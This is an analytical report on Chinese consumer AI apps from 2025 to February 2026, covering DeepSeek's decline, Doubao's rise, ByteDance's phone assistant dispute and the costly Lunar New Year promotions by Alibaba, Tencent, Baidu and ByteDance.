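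Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* reported a drop from 7.2% to about 3% in the first half of 2025 and attributed the numbers to SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published *DeepSeek Debrief*. These figures don't measure DeepSeek's position among Chinese AI apps, where it still ranked first. Zhou and colleagues warn that Chinese use is poorly tracked and that their own data understate DeepSeek's reach. DeepSeek's decline in China was slower but continued for months.

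The most common explanation for DeepSeek's decline is slow and unreliable service. Asia Business Daily lists delayed responses, unstable operation and wrong answers among the problems that followed the launch. Zhou and colleagues argue that the delays were deliberate. A company that runs a model can process many requests in one batch, which uses less computing power per answer but makes each person wait longer. In May 2025, developers using DeepSeek's own service waited many seconds for the first word of a reply, while some other companies offered the same model at the same price with much shorter delays. Microsoft charged two and a half times as much and began its replies 25 seconds sooner.

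On this account, DeepSeek wanted to keep as many chips as possible for research, because American export controls had made them scarce in China. The measurements cover the developer service, so they are only indirect evidence about the app. Delays also don't explain the timing very well, since the servers were presumably under the greatest strain in February, when new users were arriving fastest, and the app kept growing.

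DeepSeek's lack of consumer features fits the timing better. Its app was mainly a place to type questions and read answers. Once the novelty of R1 had worn off, people had fewer reasons to return to it than to Doubao, which offered voice, video and picture tools. 许 writes that DeepSeek put little money or development into its commercial products. According to Asia Business Daily, Liang Wenfeng had said that long-term technical progress came before revenue or user numbers. DeepSeek may have had a slow service and a plain app because it had little interest in running a consumer business.

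QuestMobile's explanation was that people were losing interest in general chatbots and turning to AI apps for particular tasks. Tencent's ima.copilot and 360 Wenku, both made for office work, increased their monthly users by 190% and 135% in the second quarter. Two study aids, Kuaidui AI and ByteDance's Doubao Aixue, ranked fifth and sixth among consumer AI apps. In a joint report, QuestMobile and the *National Business Daily* declared that the phase of mere "chatbots" was over, according to Tech Edition. Doubao does not fit this explanation well, because it was also a general chatbot and grew by 30% in the same quarter.

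Many reports also blamed the delay of R2, R1's planned successor, which the press had expected in May. Tech Edition cites reports by Reuters and The Information that linked the delay to American restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip. A new model might have brought DeepSeek another wave of publicity. DeepSeek did release an improved R1 in late May, with particular gains in coding, but better answers alone were evidently not enough to bring people back. Visits to its website fell by nearly 30% in June, according to 许.

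The last explanation is that many people kept using DeepSeek's model in other companies' products. Asia Business Daily reported that some analysts thought the decline was exaggerated because the statistics leave out use through Baidu, Tencent and car software. Zhou and colleagues found that use of DeepSeek's models on other companies' servers had grown almost twentyfold since R1's release. Their data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, so they don't measure use by ordinary people in China. 许 gives the same figure for Baidu, Alibaba and Yuanbao, but may have taken it from the OpenRouter data.

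The Chinese evidence is mixed on whether DeepSeek's users moved to other apps that offered its model. Yuanbao offered it, but Yuanbao's downloads fell by 54% in the second quarter, so it was not simply picking up the users that DeepSeek's app lost. But the number of people using AI on their phones each month rose from 680 million in June to 729 million in September, while nearly 60% of AI-native apps lost users, according to Parameter. AI features inside other apps were reaching far more people than standalone AI apps, and Baidu's search app was one of the largest examples. Someone who switched from DeepSeek's app to Baidu's may still have been getting answers from R1, but would have counted as a lost DeepSeek user in QuestMobile's ranking of AI-native apps.

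## October 2025 to 14 February 2026: Doubao's position when version 2.0 was launched

By September 2025 Doubao was again first among Chinese AI apps, with 172 million monthly users in QuestMobile's data. Over the following winter, journalists most often quoted a weekly figure from a QuestMobile report on AI apps in the second half of the year. MEXC's *QuestMobile report* (2025), a reprint of a news item from 23 December, gave totals for the top three apps. KrASIA's *Doubao tops China’s AI app rankings* (2025) named the top five a few days later.

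### QuestMobile's ranking for 8 to 14 December

The table shows the six AI-native apps with the most weekly users, in millions, in the week of 8 to 14 December 2025.

| Rank | App | Owner | Main purpose | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doubao | ByteDance | General assistant | 155 |
| 2 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | General assistant | 81.56 |
| 3 | Yuanbao | Tencent | General assistant | 20.84 |
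| 4 | Ant Afu | Ant Group | Health questions | 10.25 |
| 5 | Qwen | Alibaba | General assistant | 8.72 |
| 6 | Doubao Aixue | ByteDance | Help with schoolwork | 7.22 |

Doubao had 1.9 times as many weekly users as DeepSeek and more than seven times as many as Yuanbao. It had 26 million more than the next five apps' combined total of 128.6 million. Anyone who used two of those five apps counts twice in that total, so Doubao's lead in distinct users was larger. One of the five, Doubao Aixue, also belongs to ByteDance.

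In August, Doubao led DeepSeek by only about 10%, with 157 million monthly users to DeepSeek's 143 million. The August figures count monthly users and the December figures count weekly users, so the 10% and 90% leads are not directly comparable. Part of the increase may be because Doubao's users came back more often than DeepSeek's.

Monthly figures from another tracker, MoonFox, suggest that the gap did widen. AppGrowing's *移动广告流量观察白皮书* (2026), a white paper on mobile advertising, reprints MoonFox's list of the 40 largest apps of any kind in December 2025. Doubao ranked 29th with 218.9 million monthly users, between the video app Bilibili and the app of ICBC, China's largest bank. DeepSeek is not on the list, and the app in 40th place had 140 million users. If MoonFox considered DeepSeek for the list, Doubao had at least 56% more monthly users than DeepSeek.

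Douyin had 758 million monthly users on the same list, so Doubao had about 29% as many users as Douyin. The ratio was about 8% in November 2024, according to QuestMobile. The two trackers' methods differ, but probably not by enough to explain a change of that size.

QuestMobile's ranking covers only AI-native apps, but 81.5% of the 205 new AI applications the company counted for its report were in-app AI. The ranking also understates Alibaba's strength in AI. MoonFox put Quark, an Alibaba browser with AI search, at 158 million monthly users in December, many times Qwen's weekly total.

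### The report of 100 million daily users

On 24 December 2025 the Chinese business outlet 36Kr reported that Doubao had passed 100 million daily users, 28 months after its release. ByteDance had not announced the figure. TechNode attributed it to people familiar with the company's internal data, while KrASIA, which published 36Kr's article in English, wrote that multiple sources had confirmed it.

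The figure is high compared with QuestMobile's weekly count, but possible. If 100 million people used Doubao on an average day and 155 million used it in a week, the average weekly user opened it on about four and a half days out of seven. That would be frequent use for an app that many people use to look things up or edit a photo.

The insiders' figure may also have included use on the web and on computers, which the company can see but a ranking of phone apps leaves out. "Passed 100 million" may also describe Doubao's best day so far rather than its average. QuestMobile's count for one day in early February was about 81 million.

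KrASIA's sources also said that retention had stayed strong throughout 2025, but gave no percentage. This is hard to reconcile with Doubao's second-quarter downloads, which were about three times its gain in monthly users. Retention may have improved later in the year, or the sources may have meant that established users tended to stay.

ByteDance also sells businesses access to its models, and use of the models was growing faster than the number of people using the app. According to TechNode, the models were processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day by December, about three times as many as in May.

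### The claim about marketing costs

The same insiders said ByteDance had spent less on marketing and acquiring users for Doubao than for any of its other products that had reached 100 million daily users. They did not give spending figures.

AppGrowing's ad counts give the claim some support. Its white paper lists the 50 apps with the most mobile ads in 2025. The top ten includes Tencent's Yuanbao and three ByteDance apps: Douyin, the short-drama app Hongguo and the fiction app Fanqie. Qwen is lower on the list, and Doubao is not on it. The ranking counts separate ads, not spending or reach, but it suggests that ByteDance bought much less publicity for Doubao than for its entertainment apps.

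The comparison is less impressive once the value of ByteDance's own advertising space is counted. For example, if Douyin showed a promotion for Doubao 100 million times, in space that other advertisers would have bought for 20 yuan per thousand views, ByteDance would give up 2 million yuan of revenue. If one view in a thousand led to an install, the promotion would bring in 100,000 users at a real cost of 20 yuan each. ByteDance's marketing budget might include all, some or none of that cost, depending on how the company charges its own products for space. The insiders did not say which method their comparison used.

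TechNode also credited Doubao's growth to "organic" traffic from Douyin and Toutiao, which usually means unpaid visits. The Doubao pictures people share on Douyin bring in such visits, but Douyin's recommendation system determines how many people see them. ByteDance could favour these posts without buying ads, although there is no direct evidence that it did.

Doubao also started from a better position than Toutiao and Douyin. ByteDance had to find an audience for those two apps before it could promote anything to that audience, and part of that spending later helped Doubao.

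Marketing is also a smaller part of the cost of an AI assistant than of a video app, because each answer uses computing power. Doubao gave its answers away for free. KrASIA reported that some people at ByteDance warned that the cost of serving so many users could eat into profits and that it was still unclear how the app would make money. The insiders' claim about the cost of promoting Doubao does not include the cost of running it.

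### Tencent, Alibaba and Ant

Tencent took the opposite approach with Yuanbao and advertised it heavily. Tencent owns WeChat, the messaging app that nearly everyone in China uses. It had built Yuanbao on its own model, Hunyuan, but in February 2025 it added DeepSeek's R1 and began a large advertising campaign. Lu writes in *Riding the DeepSeek wave* that Tencent was giving Hunyuan time to improve.

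Before 15 February, Doubao and Kimi each had two to three times as many ads as Yuanbao, Lu reported, citing the marketing data firm DataEye. Tencent then released 55,000 Yuanbao ads between 18 and 23 February, 345% more than in the previous six days, according to Yicai's *Tencent’s Yuanbao AI Assistant Outpaces ByteDance, MoonShot Rivals for Downloads*. On 22 February, Yuanbao passed Doubao for the first time on Apple's chart of free apps, reaching second place behind DeepSeek. Yuanbao still had less advertising than Doubao and Kimi had at their earlier peaks.

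AppGrowing estimated that Tencent's spending on Yuanbao rose steadily from February 2025 and reached nearly 6 billion yuan ($840 million) by July. KrASIA's wording is unclear about whether this is the total since February or the amount for July alone. The total is much more plausible, because even that averages about 1 billion yuan a month, compared with the roughly 170 million yuan a month that AppGrowing estimated for all Chinese AI companies together in the third quarter of 2024.

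Tencent probably spent much less than 6 billion yuan in cash. Yicai reported that it advertised Yuanbao in nearly all its own products, as well as on outside sites such as Bilibili and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. It also bought ads on Baidu searches for "deepseek". AppGrowing works from typical advertising prices, so it would tend to count an ad in WeChat at the market rate, even though Tencent was in effect paying itself. The claim about Doubao's low marketing costs may have left out this kind of spending, so comparing it with the 6 billion yuan for Yuanbao may exaggerate the difference between the two companies.

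Even so, the campaign produced little lasting use. Estimated advertising spending comes to nearly 290 yuan for each of Yuanbao's 20.84 million weekly users in December, some of whom would have come without it. Yuanbao's downloads had already fallen by 54% in the second quarter, while Tencent's spending was still rising. Yuanbao had less than a seventh of Doubao's weekly users, although it too had an owner with a huge audience, the usual explanation for Doubao's success, and also had the most talked-about model of early 2025.

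Alibaba made its main attempt in November 2025, when it relaunched its little-used chatbot, Tongyi, as Qwen. The name came from its AI models, which were already popular with developers worldwide. KrASIA reported that Qwen gained more than 30 million monthly users within 23 days, although QuestMobile counted only 8.72 million weekly users at about the same time. Alibaba could also connect the app to its own shopping, food delivery and travel services, so users could ask for something and then buy it. ByteDance was exploring similar uses of AI in Douyin's online shop.

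Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment app Alipay, had a more specialised app, Ant Afu, which answers questions about health. KrASIA calls it by its earlier name, AQ. With 10.25 million weekly users, it ranked above Qwen in December, which suggests that a specialised app could attract people whom general assistants had not fully satisfied. Ant's general assistant, Lingguang, ranked tenth. Its daily users had increased sevenfold, according to MEXC's reprint, but a new app can grow that much from a very small base.

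Even if no one used both apps, Afu and Qwen together had 19 million weekly users, about an eighth of Doubao's total. In mid-December, none of the other large technology companies was close to Doubao. Its nearest competitor was still DeepSeek, which promoted its app far less than Tencent or Alibaba did.

### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, which makes no phones, was also trying to reach people before they opened any app, as phone makers' assistants do. On 1 December 2025 it introduced the Doubao Phone Assistant on the Nubia M153, a phone it had developed with ZTE, a Chinese phone and telecoms equipment maker. ZTE sold the phone for 3,499 yuan (about $495) in small numbers, as a preview for developers and other early testers. ByteDance planned to license the assistant to other Chinese phone makers, according to a report on the financial site Eastmoney cited by Scientific American.

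The assistant could operate other apps for the phone's owner. If asked to book a ticket, order goods or reply to a message, it would read the screen and then tap and type as a person would. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) explains that it did this with an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which phone makers normally keep for their own system software. Other companies did not have to cooperate or build a special connection for it.

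Several of them objected within days. When the assistant tried to use WeChat, the app reported an abnormal login environment and logged the owner out. Apps from Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told people to turn the assistant off before continuing. Alipay, the shopping apps Taobao and Pinduoduo, and the food-ordering app Ele.me also limited what the assistant could do, according to Tech Edition's *ByteDance faces growing resistance as Chinese apps block its AI-driven smartphone* (2025).

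ByteDance said that the assistant used the permission only with the owner's consent and would not make payments or confirm the owner's identity. On 6 December the company nevertheless suspended the assistant's use with banking and payment apps, blocked its use in competitive games and stopped it from collecting rewards that apps offer to human users. It also removed the assistant's ability to control WeChat. The assistant could still use Meituan's delivery service and ByteDance's Douyin.

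Some of the companies that restricted the phone competed with Doubao. Tencent, Alibaba and Ant owned WeChat, Taobao and Alipay, and each also had an assistant in QuestMobile's top five. They had an obvious interest in keeping people from reaching their services through ByteDance. The banks and Pinduoduo also restricted the phone, but they had no assistant in the ranking. Software that can read a screen and press buttons is a security problem for any app that handles money. WeChat said it had not acted deliberately and that its ordinary security controls might have caused the logouts.

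The phone could hardly have affected Doubao's user numbers. ZTE reopened applications to buy it on 16 December, but there was no plan to increase production, according to MEXC's *Doubao AI phones have resumed sales* (2025). QuestMobile might also have counted the phone's assistant as a phone-maker assistant and left it out of the Doubao app's total. Most people still had to install Doubao and choose to open it.

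### Who used Doubao

Surveys of all generative AI users are the best guide to who used Doubao, because its market share was so large that its users probably resembled AI users in general. In CNNIC's survey for December 2025, generative AI users were younger than other internet users and included many students. Doubao Aixue's place in QuestMobile's top six also suggests heavy demand for help with schoolwork.

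People also commonly used Doubao to make pictures and videos. KrASIA credited ByteDance's image model, Seedream, and its video model, Seedance, with continuing to give people new creative uses for the app. It did not report how many users made pictures or how often, so it is unclear whether people kept returning for these tools or mostly came once to try a popular effect.

When ByteDance launched Doubao 2.0, it released a breakdown of how businesses that rent its models used them. Their most common request was to process material such as long documents and charts. The breakdown provides little evidence of what people ask the free app at home.

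### The launch of Doubao 2.0

ByteDance released Doubao 2.0, a new family of models formally called Doubao-Seed-2.0 and not a redesigned app, on 14 February 2026. The strongest general version, Pro, became available in the Doubao app the same day, according to ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026). The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC reported that people could use it by choosing "expert" mode on a phone, a computer or the web. Those who never changed modes may not have noticed much difference.

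ByteDance said the new models were better at reading complicated documents, tables and charts, understanding videos up to an hour long and following instructions with several conditions. It said they could also watch live video and offer unprompted advice, for example on how someone was exercising or dressing. This would extend the video calls Doubao had offered since May 2025. The company placed most emphasis on "agents", AI systems that carry out a task in many steps instead of answering a single question.

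ByteDance claimed that Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in complex reasoning and multi-step tasks, according to Baptista (2026), in *China's ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'*. The company also acknowledged that its models still trailed the best foreign ones on some difficult tests. On 16 February, ByteDance's model ranked sixth for text and third for images on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

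These comparisons probably mattered little to Doubao's user numbers. The real alternatives for most people in China were DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Qwen, and DeepSeek's app lost users in 2025 despite the improved R1 model.

The cost of the models was more directly relevant to the free app. ByteDance said its price per token was about a tenth of that of comparable models. Developers paid 3.2 yuan for each million tokens they sent to Pro and 16 yuan for each million it produced, according to KOCPC. If 100 million people each received ten 500-token answers a day from Pro, the answers would cost 8 million yuan a day at the developers' price, or about 2.9 billion yuan a year. At ten times the price, they would cost about 29 billion yuan a year.

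ByteDance's actual costs would be different, since the price for developers is not the cost of running the model and many users would stay with lighter versions. Still, the calculation shows why low running costs would matter so much to a company with a very large free audience. A cheaper model lets it add users, or let existing users ask more, without losing as much money on each. Cost matters even more with agents, which can use many times more tokens on one task than a chatbot uses on one answer.

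The launch came two days before the Spring Festival Gala, the television show on Lunar New Year's Eve. Baptista linked the date to DeepSeek, whose R1 model had caught ByteDance and Alibaba off guard around the same holiday in 2025. People expected DeepSeek to release another major model soon, and ByteDance could hope to avoid a second holiday in which a competitor drew most of the attention by launching first. ByteDance had already attracted attention on 12 February with Seedance 2.0, a video model that spread widely on Chinese social media and won praise from Elon Musk.

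ByteDance also had a practical reason to release the new models before the Gala, because new users would then start with the improved version. Its cloud business, Volcano Engine, was the Gala's exclusive AI cloud partner, and Doubao was to provide interactive features during the broadcast. KrASIA had reported the arrangement in December, so ByteDance had known for weeks that Doubao would soon reach one of the country's largest television audiences. The company had some experience of how the Gala could help an app, since Douyin had been a partner in 2019 and 2021.

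Reports of the launch described Doubao as China's most used AI app and quoted the December ranking. Baptista correctly presented the figures as QuestMobile's most recent, published in late December, but they covered a week that ended exactly two months before the launch. When that week ended, Alibaba had only just relaunched Qwen, and the big companies had not yet begun their holiday giveaways.

On 14 February, Doubao ranked third among free iPhone apps in China on Apple's download chart, behind Alibaba's Qwen and Ant Afu, Caixin reported. An app that most interested people already have will attract fewer new downloads than one that is just becoming popular, so Doubao could rank third and still have the most users. But Qwen, which had been far behind in December, was now adding iPhone users faster than Doubao.

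## February 2026: the Lunar New Year campaigns

Qwen gained iPhone users quickly in mid-February because Alibaba was giving them free milk tea. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance also ran promotions around Lunar New Year.

Lunar New Year gives Chinese app companies a very large audience at one time. Hundreds of millions of people travel home and spend days with their families. In 2026 the public holiday lasted nine days from 15 February, longer than in most years. Someone who finds an app that gives away money can show it to relatives in person, including some who would never look for an AI assistant themselves.

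The best-known precedent is from 2015, when Alipay dominated mobile payments in China. Tencent gave out red envelopes through WeChat, and the Gala's hosts told viewers to shake their phones to take part. The campaign helped WeChat Pay gain ground on Alipay, according to Reuters' *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026). A red envelope sent through a payment service is itself a payment, so everyone who took part was already using the product. The 2026 campaigns differed in how much people had to use the AI to get their gift.

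### The four campaigns

Baidu and Tencent both announced their plans on 25 January, according to Caixin's *China’s AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026). From 26 January to 12 March, Baidu offered 500 million yuan in cash through its main app and its assistant, Ernie. To get a share, people had to try functions such as identifying an object with the camera or making a video, and the largest red envelopes held 10,000 yuan, according to app-store tracker Diandian Data's review *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026). Baidu was also the chief AI partner of Beijing television's New Year show, which is separate from the national Gala.

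Tencent's campaign ran from 1 to 23 February and offered 1 billion yuan. Users collected cash in Yuanbao and could move it to their WeChat wallets. They could also send friends links containing money, and earn extra prize draws by completing tasks such as making a picture with AI. Yuanbao reached the top of Apple's free app chart on the first day and stayed there for five days.

On 4 February, WeChat blocked the links to Yuanbao's red envelopes, although Tencent owns both apps. It also blocked links to Baidu's campaign and to Alibaba's, which began two days later. WeChat said such promotions encourage people to share links too often, which can lead to harassment (Chen, 2026, *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages*). Yuanbao then switched to "password" envelopes, which people could pass on without a direct link.

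The rule therefore applied to Tencent's own app as well as its competitors'. It may have hurt Yuanbao most, because Yuanbao's campaign relied most on sharing between friends. But users had already been able to share Yuanbao's campaign on WeChat for three days before the ban, while Qwen's campaign began after it.

Alibaba announced on 2 February that it would spend 3 billion yuan ($431 million), three times as much as Tencent. It had connected Qwen to its shopping site Taobao and its travel service Fliggy in January, so a user could now type "I want to order a milk tea", choose from drinks available nearby and pay through Alipay without leaving the app. From 6 February, anyone who downloaded or updated Qwen got a 25-yuan coupon, enough for a drink at any of more than 300,000 shops. Users got another reward for inviting a friend. A second phase, from 13 February, added cash gifts of up to 2,888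 yuan.

More people used the offer than Alibaba had prepared for. Users placed 5 million orders in the first five hours and 10 million in nine, and the app failed in several parts of the country, according to Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). Three days later, Qwen was still rejecting orders, and users were told their coupons would remain valid until 28 February, Malay Mail (2026) reported. The original deadline was 23 February, and Alibaba later extended it again, to 3 March.

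ByteDance announced its giveaway last, on 10 February, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026). From 13 to 16 February, Doubao users could win up to 8,888 yuan in cash by making New Year greetings and portraits with the app. Most received between 0.1 and 8.88 yuan, according to Deep News' *Doubao Enters AI Red Packet Competition with Top Prizes Reaching 8888 Yuan*. The Information reported that ByteDance also held a New Year's Eve draw for 100,000 technology products, including humanoid robots, drones, 3D printers and electric cars. ByteDance's biggest advantage was the Gala, where Doubao would be on screen for much of the evening.

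The market regulator summoned seven platform companies on 13 February, including Alibaba and Tencent, and told them to obey the law on unfair competition when running promotions. The law firm CMS's *China regulatory update* (2026) suggests that the meeting may have concerned the AI red envelopes. The campaigns continued for weeks after the meeting.

### What the companies spent

Morgan Stanley, an American investment bank, estimated that the four companies together spent more than 8 billion yuan. Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026), a detailed summary of the bank's report, lists more than 5 billion for Alibaba, well over 1.5 billion for ByteDance, 1 billion for Tencent and 500 million for Baidu. These figures add up to 8 billion, but those for Alibaba and ByteDance are minimums, so the true total could be considerably higher.

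The bank calculated Alibaba's figure by multiplying about 200 million orders by 25 yuan, which assumes that every order used a full coupon. Some orders may have used only part of a coupon, or none. Alibaba still probably exceeded its announced budget of 3 billion yuan, because the roughly 120 million orders in the first week would have used all of it at 25 yuan each, and another 80 million orders followed.

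The ByteDance figure of 1.5 billion yuan covers only the 100,000 prizes, which would be worth an average of 15,000 yuan each. It excludes the cash gifts and whatever ByteDance paid for its place in the Gala.

Diandian Data cites a competing estimate from the marketing data firm DataEye, which puts spending by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent alone at more than 10 billion yuan. But DataEye's figures of 6 billion for Alibaba, 1.5 to 2 billion for ByteDance and 1 billion for Tencent add up to 9 billion at most. The two estimates are closer than the headline totals make them look, and in both, Alibaba spent at least three times as much as ByteDance.

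### Gala night

The Gala had its highest audience share in 13 years, according to Xinhua data cited in *No Cross-talk for the First Time in 43 Years!* (Li, Yang and Yu, 2026). ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, was the official partner, but viewers saw far more of Doubao. It appeared in slogans and comedy sketches and as a voice assistant, and its app translated lyrics and gave background on the performances live, according to Caixin's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026).

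ByteDance's models also generated some of the show's visuals. About a month earlier, the directors had asked Volcano Engine to animate an ink painting of horses. Engineers used Seedance 2.0, which was then only about 30% of the way through training, according to Cheng in *ByteDance turns Lunar New Year gala into an AI bonanza*. After another segment, the hosts revealed that ByteDance's AI had made the pictures. Throughout the evening, they urged viewers to open Doubao and make a greeting or a portrait of themselves.

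ByteDance reported 1.9 billion "AI interactions" but did not define the term. Dao Insights' *ByteDance turns Spring Festival Gala into AI showcase with Doubao surge* says that the total includes everything from tapping a prompt to generating a reply, which would be a very broad definition. Some reports give the total for the broadcast, while Cheng gives it for all of New Year's Eve.

Users made more than 50 million portraits and 100 million greetings, which account for about 8% of the 1.9 billion interactions. The rest could be questions, prize draws or taps. QuestMobile counted 144.5 million Doubao users that day, so the average was about 13 interactions each, which would be high for conversation during an evening of television with family but low for taps.

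Volcano Engine handled 70.3 billion red-envelope interactions for Douyin at the 2021 Gala, according to EqualOcean's *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner*. That is 37 times the 2026 total, but each interaction needed far less computing power. A Volcano Engine executive estimated that an AI-generated picture takes about ten units of computing power and a red envelope less than one ten-thousandth of a unit, a factor of at least 100,000.

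At the Gala's peak, ByteDance's model processed 63.3 billion tokens in one minute. In December, ByteDance's models were already processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day, or about 35 billion a minute. If both figures cover all customers, the peak was only about 1.8 times an average minute two months earlier.

### Daily users in QuestMobile's data

User numbers show the campaigns' effects more clearly than interactions do, because QuestMobile counted users the same way for every app. The table's figures are QuestMobile's daily users, in millions. The peaks come from Morgan Stanley's analysis, and the February averages and the increases since January come from the bank Nomura's *Monthly App Tracker* (Shi and Guo, 2026).

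| App | January average | Highest day | February average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 74.5 | 144.5 (16 February) | 95.8 |
| Qwen | 5.7 | 73.5 (7 February) | 38 |
| Yuanbao | 7.0 | 40.5 (16 February) | 17.2 |
| Ernie | about 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

Doubao had about 84 million daily users on 10 February, so it gained 60.5 million in the six days to the Gala. Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026), a second summary of the bank's report, mistakenly describes this as a one-day increase. Doubao's weekly users reached 253 million in the week of 16 to 22 February, 41% more than its average for the year so far.

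Alibaba's campaign brought its previously little-used Qwen app close to Doubao's usual level for one weekend. Qwen had 58.5 million users on 6 February, the campaign's first day, and 73.5 million the next day. The second figure was one million below Doubao's daily average for January and about 10 million below Doubao's figure for 10 February.

Qwen also came close to Doubao in weekly users, with 165 million in the week of 9 to 15 February against a 2026 average of 179 million for Doubao. News reports on the launch of Doubao 2.0 that week still quoted the December ranking, which had DeepSeek in second place, although Qwen had already passed the December figures of both apps. Doubao was very probably still first that week, but Qwen was now its closest competitor, and the lead was far smaller than in the December ranking.

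How much Qwen gained depends on its starting point. Morgan Stanley estimated that Qwen had about 17 million daily users before the campaign, which makes its gain 56.5 million, slightly less than Doubao's. But TechNode's *Alibaba unifies AI branding under Qwen* (2026) reported that the peak was 940% higher than in the previous period, which implies a start of about 7 million, much closer to the January average. The summary of Morgan Stanley's report also gives 17 million as Qwen's average weekly users, so someone may have mistaken the weekly figure for a daily one. If Qwen started at 7 million, it had gained about 66 million daily users at its peak, more than Doubao did.

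Qwen gained users without reducing Doubao's daily total. Doubao had more users on 10 February, four days into Alibaba's campaign and before ByteDance's own giveaway began, than on an average day in January. Doubao had also grown a year earlier, while DeepSeek overtook it. In both cases, many people seem to have added a new app and kept using their old one.

Yuanbao's figures show how a short promotion affects different measures. It had 56 million weekly users in the week that began on 16 February, 40.5 million of whom opened it that day. Tencent reported more than 50 million daily users, well above QuestMobile's count, and 114 million monthly users. Baidu got very little for its 500 million yuan. Ernie never reached a million daily users, and use of Baidu's main app fell from week to week despite the gifts.

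### Time spent in the apps

The average user spent less time per day in each of the three larger apps during the campaigns. QuestMobile's average for Doubao fell 15%, from 10.2 minutes per user to 8.7 in the week of 16 to 22 February. Yuanbao's average over three weeks was about 6.5 minutes, about 32% below January. Qwen's average fell 51%, from 6.3 minutes to about 3.

Average time per user falls when many people visit briefly, even if regular users don't change their habits. Total time still rose. At just 3 minutes a day each, Qwen's 38 million daily users in February would have spent 114 million minutes a day in the app, about three times as much as its 5.7 million users did in January.

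By the same calculation, people spent more than 800 million minutes a day in Doubao, at least seven times as much as in Qwen. If Qwen's users averaged closer to 5 minutes a day that month, as they did in the week before the holiday, Doubao's lead in time spent was still more than 4 to 1. Its lead in daily users was only 2.5 to 1.

Wallstreetcn attributes the short visits to Qwen's users coming only to place an order. That is probably right, but a good ordering service should make quick visits possible. A person who buys lunch in two minutes every day may be a more valuable customer than one who chats for ten, so time spent is a better measure of Doubao's kind of use than of Qwen's.

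### Which apps kept their new users

AICPB judged that Qwen kept its new users best. Its data, reported by Pan and Goh for Reuters on 25 February, showed that Qwen, Doubao and Yuanbao all lost daily users after New Year's Eve. Qwen lost the smallest share, falling from a peak of 30 million to 22 million on 21 February. AICPB credited Qwen's "practical, everyday use cases" and said that Doubao and Yuanbao both had trouble retaining users. MoonFox also found only a modest decline for Qwen, according to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026).

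Using QuestMobile's data, Morgan Stanley's analysts also ranked Qwen first for retention, ahead of Doubao and Yuanbao. But they attributed this to Alibaba extending its coupons to 3 March, which gave people a reason to keep opening the app after the holiday. They said Qwen's numbers would mean little until the coupons ran out.

The timing of the data favours Morgan Stanley's view over AICPB's. AICPB based its conclusion on figures up to 21 February, ten days before the coupons expired, so those figures could not show what people did without them. Qwen's orders also fell while the coupons were still valid, from about 17 million a day in the campaign's first week to about 7 million a day from then until 23 February.

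Some evidence suggests that free drinks were not Qwen's only appeal. QuestMobile classed only 19.7 million of Qwen's 73.5 million users on 7 February, or 27%, as taking part in the promotion. The others may have come to try the assistant, but the service was overloaded, so many may have wanted a coupon and failed to get one. Qwen's average of 38 million daily users for the month also means that it had roughly 40 million on a typical day from 8 February to the end of the month. That was about seven times as many as in January, though Alibaba was still paying for orders during those weeks.

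AICPB and Morgan Stanley both compared an app's total users before and after a peak. This is only a rough guide to retention, because it does not track individual people. If 10 million newcomers leave an app and 10 million others arrive, its total stays the same even though it kept none of the first group. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver interviewed in Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026), ordered one free milk tea through Qwen and went back to Doubao. His order added one user to Qwen's total for that day, but would have reduced Doubao's only if he didn't use Doubao that day.

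AICPB and Morgan Stanley agreed about Yuanbao's decline. AICPB found that it fell the most of the three apps, and Morgan Stanley found that it dropped back almost to where it started. Doubao also fell far from its peak, but Morgan Stanley concluded that it settled above its pre-holiday level.

### Television and shopping

ByteDance used television to get as many people as possible to try Doubao on one evening. Television reaches people who don't follow technology news or have friends who send them links. Diandian Data found that people over 50 made up a much larger share of Doubao's users than of similar apps' users, while many of Qwen's were aged 24 to 30. The Gala also seems to have helped a much smaller app, Ant Group's health assistant Ant Afu, which featured in a sketch about a blood-pressure monitor and was first on Apple's chart the next day, with Doubao third. But Afu's daily App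 Store downloads had already passed those of Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao on 13 February, three days before the Gala, and Afu was also offering new users cash.

Television also looks like a cheap way to gain users. Dividing Morgan Stanley's minimum cost estimates by the rise in average daily users from January to February gives about 70 yuan per added daily user for ByteDance, 98 for Tencent and 153 for Alibaba. ByteDance's true figure is higher, because the estimate excludes the Gala fee and the cash gifts. To match Alibaba's cost per user, ByteDance would have had to spend about 3.3 billion yuan in total, more than twice the value of the prizes. Seedance 2.0 and the new models released on 14 February may also have contributed to Doubao's growth.

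This approach was weak at retaining users, because a New Year portrait gave them no reason to open the app the next morning. ByteDance had to rely on Doubao's other uses, such as answering questions and helping with homework. That was a reasonable bet, since Doubao's users already spent ten minutes a day in the app. Yuanbao also used gifts to attract users but was less successful at keeping them.

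The coupon made people practise what Alibaba hoped would become a habit, much as WeChat's red envelopes had in 2015. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Michigan Public that Alibaba wants Qwen to be the starting point for everything people do online. Alibaba can also earn money from the resulting purchases, because it owns the shopping site and the travel service, and its affiliate Ant Group runs the payment app. Some of its 153 yuan per user therefore also promoted its shopping business. ByteDance had no comparable way to earn money from a free chatbot.

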